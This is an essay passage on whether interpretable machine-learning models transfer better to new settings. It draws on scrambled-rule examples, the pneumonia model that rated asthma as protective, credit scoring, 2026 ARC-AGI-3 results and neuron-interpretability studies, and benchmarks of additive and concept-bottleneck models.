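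Now suppose a programmer scrambles both rules in the same way, as software companies sometimes do to keep competitors from reading their code. The scrambled version of "follow A" turns the record into long numbers, puts them through a million additions and multiplications that mean nothing individually, and outputs the value of cue A. Each scrambled rule gives the same answer as its plain version for every possible record, so it has the same scores.

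| Model | Can people read it? | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| Follow B | Yes | 95% | 10% |
| Scrambled A | No | 80% | 80% |
| Scrambled B | No | 95% | 10% |

We count a model as transferring if it is right for at least 75% of patients at the new hospital. By that standard, neither property guarantees the other. "Follow B" is interpretable but does not transfer, and Scrambled A transfers but nobody can read it.

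If the record held only these two entries, a person could decode the scrambled programs by trying all four possible inputs. With forty more entries that the programs ignore, there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible records, which is too many to try. Someone could test a few thousand and conclude that the output probably follows cue A, but those tests could miss an exception for a rare combination of entries. Anyone reading the plain rule can see that it has no exceptions.

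A person who reads the plain rule "follow B" cannot predict the failure from the rule alone. They also need to know that the new hospital uses the ward code differently.

### Why scores cannot settle transparency

The example is artificial, but the reasoning behind it applies to any model. Let *p* be a program and *f*ₚ the function it computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. The expected loss of *p* on a new distribution Q depends only on how its outputs compare with the correct answers, so the program affects the loss only through *f*ₚ. Two programs that compute the same function therefore have the same expected loss on every distribution. Transparency concerns the steps a program takes from input to output, which can be very different even when two programs compute the same function. Test scores therefore can't establish whether a model is transparent, however varied the test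 settings are.

Transparency does not guarantee transfer either. Someone who has read a program completely knows its function, but not the new distribution Q. For any fixed classifier, we can construct a distribution on which every answer is wrong by keeping the inputs and changing the correct answers. So no internal property of a model, including readability, can guarantee good performance without an assumption about the new distribution. "Follow A", for example, transfers if we assume that the blood marker will still agree with the diagnosis 80% of the time.

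The philosopher Thomas Grote reaches the same conclusion about medical models in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), writing that transparency is, strictly speaking, "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good generalisation. Developers could make a model generalise well without understanding it, either by training it on a dataset so large and diverse that the model hardly ever leaves its training conditions, or by removing all the misleading information from the data.

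Grote doubts that either would work by itself in medicine. Medical datasets are usually small, partly because privacy rules restrict sharing, and they contain too many potentially misleading variables for developers to remove them all. Grote therefore still favours building interpretable components into medical models, because opacity makes it harder for auditors to find what a model relies on. This practical argument is compatible with the four-model example, which shows that all four combinations are possible but not how often each occurs among models trained in practice.

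### When interpretability is also a matter of outputs

The argument from scores assumes that interpretability concerns a program's steps. Some post-hoc explanation methods don't examine those steps. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single prediction by feeding the model many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model to its outputs. Apart from random variation in the copies, LIME would explain plain A and scrambled A identically, by naming cue A. Someone who calls a model interpretable whenever LIME explains it well must call the two equally interpretable.

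This objection succeeds against one premise of the argument. If interpretability depends only on outputs, two programs with the same outputs cannot differ in it. Grote uses a distinction by the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A model is functionally opaque to people who don't know how it functions as a whole, and structurally opaque to people who don't know how its code implements that function. Someone who learns by experiment that scrambled A follows the blood marker has reduced its functional opacity, but understands its million arithmetic steps no better than before.

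But even on this weaker notion, neither property guarantees the other. "Follow B" is a short and accurate explanation of a model that fails at the new hospital. A model can also transfer without being interpretable. Suppose a model follows cue A except on an arbitrary list of 5% of records, where it gives the opposite answer, and the list is unrelated to whether cue A is right. Its accuracy at both hospitals is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77%, so it transfers by the 75% standard, but no short rule reproduces its behaviour. "Follow A" matches 95% of its answers, which may satisfy someone who wants a rough summary, but not a patient who wants to know why the model went against the blood marker in her case.

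A still weaker notion counts a model as interpretable if some method produces an explanation that people find plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) shows how easily a model can meet this standard. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings.

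Méloux and colleagues describe similar results for neural networks with random parameters. Methods that score the importance of input features, and even some that intervene on a network's internals, have produced plausible-looking explanations of these networks. The networks have learned nothing, so there is no reason to expect them to do better than chance in any setting, familiar or new. A plausible explanation is therefore no evidence that a model works anywhere if it would look just as good for a random network. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

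### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several American institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The plan was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the project and reanalyses one of its datasets.

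The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset the neural networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed, the neural networks' lead was about 0.02.

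The project also included a less accurate system that learned readable rules. Under one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern in the data was real, even though doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

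A hospital that followed the rule when deciding whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had made the rule true. Using the model would therefore have caused a distribution shift by changing P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given a patient's record. A random split of the old records could not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in both halves had received the old care.

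This failure is a prediction, since nobody used the rule to send patients home. The researchers decided not to try the neural networks on patients and continued only with readable models such as logistic regression. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients. But they worried about patterns they did not know of. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home.

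Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern. Its readability hadn't prevented the fault, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight from negative to positive or zero.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same records. The dataset describes 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, by 46 features such as age, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model, called a GA²M, adds up separate contributions from single features and from pairs of features:

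log odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve that people can inspect as a graph, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs, which the training procedure selected from 1,035 possible pairs. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. So the readable model performed no worse than the opaque one in this comparison, although the differences are small and all come from one random split.

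The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but an editor could fix this by deleting or redrawing the asthma term. Suppose that, before the asthma term is added, a patient has the average log odds of dying, −2.2, or a risk of about 10%. An asthma term of −0.5 would lower the total to −2.7 and the predicted risk to 6.3%. Deleting the term would return the prediction to 10%, and redrawing it as +0.5 would raise it to 15.4%. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average log odds that the model assigns them.

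Caruana and colleagues found two more suspicious terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, possibly because these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed this. Its rule-based system had not learned rules about chest pain, as Caruana points out, so reading its rules could not have alerted anyone to what the neural networks might have learned.

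Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to set its prices by predicting how many patients will die. Its customers with asthma will keep receiving fast and intensive care, so a model that rates them as low-risk will be more accurate. The unedited model would therefore transfer to the insurer's task but fail at deciding whom to admit, even though it is equally readable in both uses.

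People found the asthma rule because they could read it, and they could repair it because it was in one place in the model. This is good evidence that reading a model can help people prevent a failure, which is a reason to want interpretability. But the model was just as interpretable before the repair. Anyone who claims that interpretable models must transfer would have to say that the asthma rule made the model uninterpretable, even though people discovered the rule by reading the model.

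Being able to read the model also wasn't enough to repair it. The researchers needed doctors to tell them that asthma is dangerous. Deleting the asthma term treats asthma as harmless, which is still wrong for a patient who stays at home. Choosing a positive value requires an estimate of how patients with asthma fare without prompt treatment, and the dataset contained few such patients, if any. The repaired model would probably score slightly worse on the old records, where the pattern holds, so a developer who looked only at test scores would be inclined to undo the repair.

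The graph for heart rate shows another limit. The dataset gives a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, a code meaning that staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. When Caruana and colleagues investigated the curve's odd shape, they found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered every patient's real heart rate, most of the values would fall in this gap, which is a diversity shift. Reading the graph led them to the gap, but they could not tell from the graph what risk the model should predict there.

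### Credit scores that applicants can read too

The people reading the pneumonia model wanted it to work. Borrowers reading FICO's readable credit-scoring model have other interests, and they can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. For example, a borrower who owes $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit is using 60% of the available credit. If the bank raises the limit to $10,000 and the balance stays the same, the figure falls to 30%. Borrowers can also open more accounts by applying when approval is likely.

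*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* reports that the credit companies FICO and Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings, and even suggest guides for improving them. Here readability may contribute to the failure. Applicants who better understand what raises a score can more easily raise it without improving their finances, which makes the score a worse predictor of who will repay.

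Keeping the model secret would not fully solve the problem, since applicants could still learn by trial and error. The effect also depends on what the model rewards. If it rewards paying bills on time, a borrower who starts doing so in response to a published score may really become a better risk. It also depends on who can read the model, since a lender's analysts could understand it fully while applicants knew nothing about it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns only that manipulation "may invalidate" the score's predictive power, and does not measure how much accuracy credit scores have lost this way.

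### The model's understanding and ours

Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, take robustness as a sign that the model has "a deeper, more meaningful understanding of the task". Even if they are right, a robust model is not necessarily more interpretable, because interpretability requires people to understand the model.

Either property can exist without the other. Everyone can understand the rule "follow B", but it captures the disease very poorly. People are an example of the reverse. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that humans are not transparent in any of its three senses, although they carry their skills into unfamiliar situations far better than the models of its time did. A radiologist may be reliable at every hospital she works in yet be unable to say how she recognises a tumour. If she does explain, the process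 that produced her explanation may differ from the one that produced her diagnosis.

Robustness is doubtful evidence that a model understands anything. Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as similar performance in training and testing and call it "orthogonal to performance", so a model that does equally badly in both still counts as robust. A program that answers yes-or-no questions by simulating a coin toss is robust by this definition, though it understands nothing.

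The claim becomes much more plausible for a model that is highly accurate in many different settings. Such a model can't depend mainly on cues that fail in some of those settings, so it must rely on something more stable. People may still be unable to understand how it works. For example, it might recognise a disease by a texture that appears in scans at every hospital but for which medicine has no name or concept.

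A related suggestion is that a model is easier to predict if it makes the same mistakes as people. This is partly true, though it goes further than Lipton, who suggested only that people might trust such a model. Suppose doctors label each of 100 lung scans as healthy or diseased and get 10 wrong. If a model gets the same 10 wrong, it agrees with the doctors on all 100, so they can predict its output on each scan by judging the scan themselves.

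Another model might misjudge only 5 scans, all of which the doctors get right. It would disagree with the doctors on those 5 and on the 10 they misjudge, so their predictions of its output would be right 85 times out of 100. This model is more accurate but harder to predict. The doctors also gain less from the predictable model than it seems, because all 10 of its wrong answers look right to them.

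The perfect agreement also depends on there being only two possible answers. With ten possible diagnoses, the doctors and the model could give different wrong answers for the same scan. Agreement at one hospital also does not show how the model reaches its answers. If it relies on a mark left by one type of scanner, it may make quite different mistakes from the doctors at a hospital with different scanners.

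### Large models in 2026

Striking recent examples of success in unfamiliar settings come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test in March, reports that people reliably solve the games, while AI systems at the time struggled unless developers added a lot of supporting software.

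By September, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was scoring either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software used to run it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation's secondary figures should be read with some care, because it revised five metrics after launch, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, again with software adapted to the model.

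It is uncertain how far the games lay outside the model's training distribution. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers of earlier models could expand their training data to target a benchmark directly. Still, going from struggling to near-perfect play in games that supply neither rules nor goals is strong evidence of an improved ability to handle new situations.

The scores did not show how the model works. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was impressed by the results and pleased that the system seemed to build symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had long advocated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he was disappointed that "we don't (yet?) know much about how the system actually works", which left him less confident about what it can and cannot do.

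ARC Prize examined the notes that Astra wrote while playing and found that it recorded a game's mechanics as logical rules in its own compact shorthand. In one game it noted the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. Such notes help people follow what the model is keeping track of, but they don't reveal how the network arrived at the rules. More of the working was hidden in the more successful of the two set-ups. With the software that gave 62.7%, the model carried forward only notes that it chose to keep. The software that gave 99.9% also preserved, between requests, a reasoning state that ARC Prize describes as opaque.

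Late 2026 also brought more encouraging findings about the parts of large networks, so it would be too strong to conclude that nobody can understand these networks. A neuron is a small unit in a network that combines many inputs into one number, its activation. Researchers had come to think that single neurons were nearly hopeless to interpret, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features at a time.

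Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this view was mistaken. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 90% estimate because the models, tools and standards differed. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

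Other studies support parts of this account. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, they note that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

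In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron added the word "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software (the program is called John the Ripper) and one about the Bible (John is the author of the fourth Gospel). They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

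If these results extend to systems like Astra, large models are a weaker example of transfer without interpretability than they first appeared. The results would still not show that transfer guarantees interpretability. The researchers learned what the neurons do by experimenting on the insides of openly available models, and they could not have learned it from a high score on unfamiliar games. Cammarata reports that design changes engineers had made to help an image network's deep layers learn also raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. That is a reason to look for a tendency for models that transfer better to be more interpretable, though learning better is not the same as transferring better.

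A model with readable neurons may also be hard to follow as a whole. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. In Lipton's terms, such a model might be close to decomposable but very far from simulatable. A person could look up what any one neuron does and still be unable to trace an answer from beginning to end.

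## Do interpretable models hold up better in new settings?

Some interpretable models hold up better in some new settings. In one comparison, a readable additive model usually lost less accuracy than a strong black-box model on regions missing from the training data. But image classifiers that work through named concepts were less accurate on damaged pictures than a classifier built on the same network without named concepts. Where interpretable models do better, the cause may be a property such as smoothness, which can make a model both easier to read and more likely to transfer.

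### An additive model against boosted trees

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a model from the same family as the readable pneumonia model. Both models add up a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair of features, but this one predicts a quantity, such as a house price.

Each curve is a spline, a chain of short pieces that meet at points called knots. The model uses straight and cubic pieces at three levels of detail, with 4, 16 and 64 knots, and training sets the height at each knot. The model forms the surface for two features by multiplying their splines. A penalty shrinks parameters that contribute little.

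The additive model was compared with LightGBM, a black-box model that adds up many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The data came from TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets. On TALENT's ordinary regression tests, which involve predicting a number, the additive model ranked 11th of 29.

The researchers scored both models by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the answers from their mean)

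A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean of the test answers scores 0. A model that does worse than that scores below 0, with no lower limit.

To create a diversity shift, the researchers chose a compact, connected region in the interior of each dataset, put every example inside it into the test set and trained on the rest. An arbitrary region might be easy to predict, so they searched for difficult ones. An evolutionary algorithm proposed regions in batches of 20, and a simple model trained on the data outside each region predicted the answers inside. The algorithm then moved towards regions where the simple model did worst. For most datasets the simple model was nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training examples.

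This produced hard test regions for 40 datasets. The researchers dropped datasets where both models scored below 0 in the test region, both scored above 0.9 there, or neither reached 0.5 on familiar data. Five of the remaining 22 show the range of results.

| Dataset | Additive: familiar data | Additive: hole | LightGBM: familiar data | LightGBM: hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.992 | −0.275 |
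| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.478 |
| Pole | 0.958 | 0.852 | 0.989 | 0.864 |
| kin8nm | 0.611 | 0.119 | 0.824 | 0.474 |
| Bias-correction | 0.924 | 0.111 | 0.933 | 0.748 |

The additive model's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets. Its drop was smaller by 0.247 on average (95% interval 0.048 to 0.488). It also had the higher R² inside the hole on 16 datasets, so its advantage was not just a small drop from a low starting point.

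The average overstates the typical advantage, because two datasets, Treasury and one on laptop prices, supply 62% of the total. Without them the mean advantage is about 0.10, and the median over all 22 is about 0.12. The laptop dataset arguably should not have counted, because both models score below zero on it in the supplementary figures. The additive model won on 18 of the 22 datasets, and the size of these outliers doesn't affect that count. If the two models were equally good and the datasets independent, the additive model would win at least that many only about 0.2% of the time.

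The results on the excluded datasets are less favourable to the additive model. On two of them, cpu-act and cpu-small, it scored −111 and −232 in the hole, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM on each. Including either dataset would turn the additive model's average advantage into a large disadvantage. LightGBM scored higher on 8 of the 12 datasets that the paper lists as excluded because both models scored below zero. Leaving out cases where both models fail is reasonable for some purposes, but a developer who has no data from the new region can't know in advance whether both will fail there.

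Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest that the advantage arises because a hole in a space of many features may leave no gap in any single feature. Suppose the training data contain no houses that are both large and old. They still contain large new houses and small old ones, so the curves for size and age both rest on real examples. If a small new house costs $200,000, size adds $100,000 and age subtracts $40,000, the model predicts $260,000 for a large old house. This is right if the two effects simply add, but wrong if large old houses are sought-after villas. The surface for size and age can't correct the error because it has no data in the hole.

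This explanation concerns the model's form, and the experiment can't separate the effect of form from that of readability. LightGBM is harder to read than the additive model, but it also predicts in steps, whereas splines are continuous. A smooth black-box model, such as some neural networks, might have predicted just as well in the holes. LightGBM was the only rival the researchers tested under shift, and they didn't test a correlation shift.

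It is also uncertain how readable the additive model is. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 feature pairs, but this one starts with every pair, so 20 features give 190 surfaces as well as 20 curves. The researchers plotted the curves for four datasets and thought the trends made sense, but they did not test whether other people could use them. Some plots, including the surface for footballers' height and contract release fee, also had sharp bends where there were no data.

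### Readable models also differ from one another

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 of them regression tasks. Unlike Dimitriadis and colleagues, who tested a model they had designed, they were not introducing a method of their own. This is an advantage because researchers can unintentionally favour a method they are introducing.

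For the regression tasks, Billa and colleagues sorted the examples by the value to be predicted, held out one quarter and trained on the rest. In one round, a model might train on cheaper houses and be tested on the most expensive. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and two kinds of additive model stayed at the top of the ranking. Decision trees fell in the ranking, and so did polynomial regression, which adds powers and products of the features to a linear model. For classification, the researchers changed the share of positive cases, and the rankings overlapped too much to show a clear order.

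The trees had trouble partly because a regression tree sorts each case into a group and predicts the average answer of the training examples in that group. It therefore can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data, however large the house. The trees in this study were at most six questions deep to keep them easy to follow, but being easy to follow didn't remove this limit.

The study included no black-box models and reports results on shifted data mainly as rankings, so it can't show whether interpretable models lose less accuracy than opaque ones. Some of the easiest models to read were among those that fell in the rankings, which makes a claim about "interpretable models" in general too broad.

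### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts people have names for, such as "striped" or "black wings". It then predicts the answer from those estimates, often by a weighted sum. A person can read the last step, but the network that estimates the concepts is usually a black box.

In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) trained an inherently interpretable model to rate emotions in film music, such as tension and tenderness. The model first estimates seven musical qualities, including melodiousness and dissonance. They compared it with an ordinary network and with a network of the same shape whose seven middle values had no assigned meaning. They made small changes to the test recordings, repeatedly adjusting each recording in the direction that most increased the model's error.

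These adversarial changes raised the error of both black-box networks much more than that of the concept model. The concept model was about as robust as black-box networks trained partly on such altered recordings. It was slightly less accurate on clean recordings, where its predictions correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the two black-box networks.

The network of the same shape shows that the bottleneck alone does not explain the concept model's greater stability. But the concept model also learned from musicians' ratings of 5,000 clips, while the black-box networks learned only from 360 film excerpts. More varied data might have made any of the networks more stable. The test set had only about 36 excerpts. Adversarial changes are also an unusual kind of shift, so a model that withstands them could still fail on a different style of music.

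Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, used changes closer to those that might occur in real photographs, such as noise, blur, fog and dead pixels. They tested three concept models built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. For comparison, they also tested CLIP without further training and a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's output of 512 unnamed numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The figures for damaged pictures average ten kinds of damage at medium severity.

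| Model | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: damaged | Birds: clean | Birds: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM (concepts) | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |
| Label-free CBM (concepts) | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM (concepts) | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |
| CLIP, no further training | 68.3 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 41.0 |

The linear classifier without concepts was the most accurate in every column. On ImageNet, it lost 23.0 points of accuracy on the damaged pictures. Two of the concept models lost slightly less, 22.3 points, but were still less accurate than the linear classifier on those pictures. On the birds, the linear classifier lost 22.3 points and the concept models lost between 26.9 and 40.7.

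Part of the problem is that a concept layer can magnify small changes. In one photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the activation of DCBM's leading concept from 0.00066 to 0.00058. DCBM divides each activation by its usual spread, which was only 0.00003 for this concept, so the standardised value fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model then classified the cockatoo as an egret. These results all come from one version of CLIP and artificially damaged images, but they are direct evidence against the idea that basing a prediction on named concepts makes it more robust.

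Another advantage of concepts is that a person can correct them. A doctor who can still read a noisy X-ray could tell the model which signs are present, and the model would update its diagnosis. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies how well such corrections work on shifted data.

The benefit depends on how strictly the model keeps to its concepts. On bird photographs with only a quarter of the usual concepts, a strict bottleneck was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary network. Newer designs let extra information from the image bypass the concepts, and the best of them reached about 74.5%. But the bypass also carried the effects of noise added to the photographs, so even after someone corrected every concept, a model with a bypass was much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. The strict bottleneck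 did equally well on both once all its concepts were corrected, because its last step used only those concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed a model that relies less on the bypass when its prediction of a concept is uncertain. It responded better to corrections on noisy images than the earlier designs. Without corrections, though, noise in 5% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, and that of an earlier design with a bypass from 74.4% to 24.1%.

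*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern under a correlation shift. The models had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the link between colour and answer was reversed in testing. Every concept model failed, including one that arranges its concepts by cause and effect. When the researchers supplied the correct digit, this causal model was right about 90% of the time, the largest improvement of any model. The concepts let people correct the network but did not stop it from misreading the digits.

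### Training a network to look at the right thing

Another approach is to train a network so that explanations of its predictions look right. In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020) used about 25,000 photographs in which people had outlined the objects. On every fifth pass through the data, they computed a saliency map for each photograph. If the map's most influential point fell outside the labelled object, they blocked the network's activations everywhere except on the object.

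They then tested the network, without retraining, on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including paintings, sketches and computer graphics. Its accuracy was on average 2.56% higher in relative terms than that of a network with ordinary training, or a little over one percentage point, since average accuracy was only about 51%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, at 62.0% compared with 61.9%.

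Ten online workers also compared the two networks' saliency maps for each of 1,321 photographs, and the new network's map won on 67% of them, with many of the rest tied. This figure overstates how often people would prefer the new map on a random photograph, because the researchers chose photographs where an automatic measure already rated it as better. A better saliency map also doesn't make the network transparent, because it shows where the network's evidence is but not how the network uses it.

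A related kind of model for text, called select-then-predict, selects a few words and then predicts from those alone, so a reader knows exactly which words the prediction is based on. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested two such models on text from unfamiliar domains and found that they performed about as well as models that read the full text.

### How one cause can produce both

The outlines in the photographs probably explain both of Zunino and colleagues' results. Training with them led the network to rely on the object, which made its saliency maps more sensible and reduced its dependence on backgrounds that change between settings. The better maps may therefore not have caused the better transfer.

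A shared cause can produce a strong statistical link between two properties even if neither affects the other. Suppose half of all models are smooth, meaning that their predictions change gradually as the inputs change. Among smooth models, 80% are readable and 70% transfer. Among the rest, 20% are readable and 30% transfer. Within each group, readable and unreadable models transfer equally often. Over all the models together, the readable ones still transfer more often:

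P(transfers | readable) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%
P(transfers | not readable) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%

Making models more readable would improve transfer if it meant making them smoother, but not if it meant only renaming the variables or drawing better graphs. Someone who saw only these two figures might miss this distinction.

Smoothness is a plausible shared cause of interpretability and generalisation in the additive-model benchmark. A smooth curve is easy to understand and often gives sensible predictions where training data is missing. But a function that is smooth in twenty features at once, which nobody can picture, might predict just as well there.

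Interpretable models may also hold up better because training has fewer models to choose from. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction to a smaller set of models that people can understand. The restriction can never improve the best model available, but it can make a good one easier to find. Suppose the best neural network for a task is wrong 5% of the time and the best short rule is wrong 8% of the time. With few examples, training might produce a network that is wrong 12% of the time and a rule that is wrong 9% of the time. With a million examples, training would probably come close to the best of each kind, and the network would be more accurate.

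A standard bound from learning theory makes this more precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

|test error − training error| ≤ *c* · √((*d* + log(1/δ)) / *m*)

Here test error is the expected error on new data from the training distribution, *m* is the number of training examples and *c* is a constant. The VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of examples that the models in the set can label in every possible way. A smaller set usually has a smaller *d*, and so a tighter bound.

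The bound does not depend on whether people can read the models. If a programmer scrambled every short rule in the set, as in the diagnosis example, the rules would still compute the same functions and *d* would not change. Any benefit therefore comes from restricting the set of models, not from people's ability to understand those that remain. The bound also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee when the distribution shifts.

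An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a model with fewer concepts to read is not necessarily more robust. They measured how much each concept's score changed when they damaged a picture, then removed the least stable concepts and retrained the model's last step. On bird photographs, one model kept a quarter of its 1,024 concepts, and its accuracy rose by 9.5 points on damaged pictures and fell by 0.5 on clean ones. When the researchers instead kept the same number of concepts chosen at random, accuracy on damaged pictures fell below that of the full model.

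Constraints from experts can also make a model easier to interpret and help it transfer. A lender might require that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk of default. The curve is then easier to read because it never turns downwards, and sparse training data can't make it dip. The constraint helps only if the expert's rule holds in the new setting. A rule that asthma never lowers the risk of death would improve the pneumonia model for deciding whom to admit, but make it less accurate for the insurer.

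Researchers have studied adversarial training as a possible shared cause in more detail. It trains a network on inputs altered to do as much damage as possible within a small limit:

minimise the average of max ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over the training examples,
where the maximum runs over all alterations *δ* smaller than the limit

Adversarial training is similar to worst-group training, but it trains the network on the most harmful small changes to its inputs instead of on the group where it performs worst. The network therefore has to rely less on faint patterns that a tiny change can reverse.

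The effect also appears in the network's gradients, which measure how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output and can be plotted as a simple saliency map. Hoedt and colleagues cite earlier work in which robust networks had saliency maps that were easier to understand, and other studies in which training for interpretable gradients made networks more robust. In a review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) were more cautious. They wrote that studies suggested robust networks were easier for people to understand, but discussed the benefits only "if this property were to be confirmed".

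*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarially trained networks were less accurate than standard networks on ImageNet but often did better at transfer learning, in which a network is trained further on another task. This does not show that the networks would have worked on the other tasks without further training.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later argued, in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to transfer between domains. They attributed the benefit of adversarial training to regularisation, meaning restrictions on the functions a network can learn, and gave examples in which more robust models transferred worse. On this account, adversarial training helps when it restricts the network suitably, and other restrictions could help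 as much without improving the gradients.

Some training settings might improve both transfer and interpretability. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger steps during training made networks both less reliant on misleading features and easier to compress. A compressed network has fewer parts to examine, although people may still not understand them.

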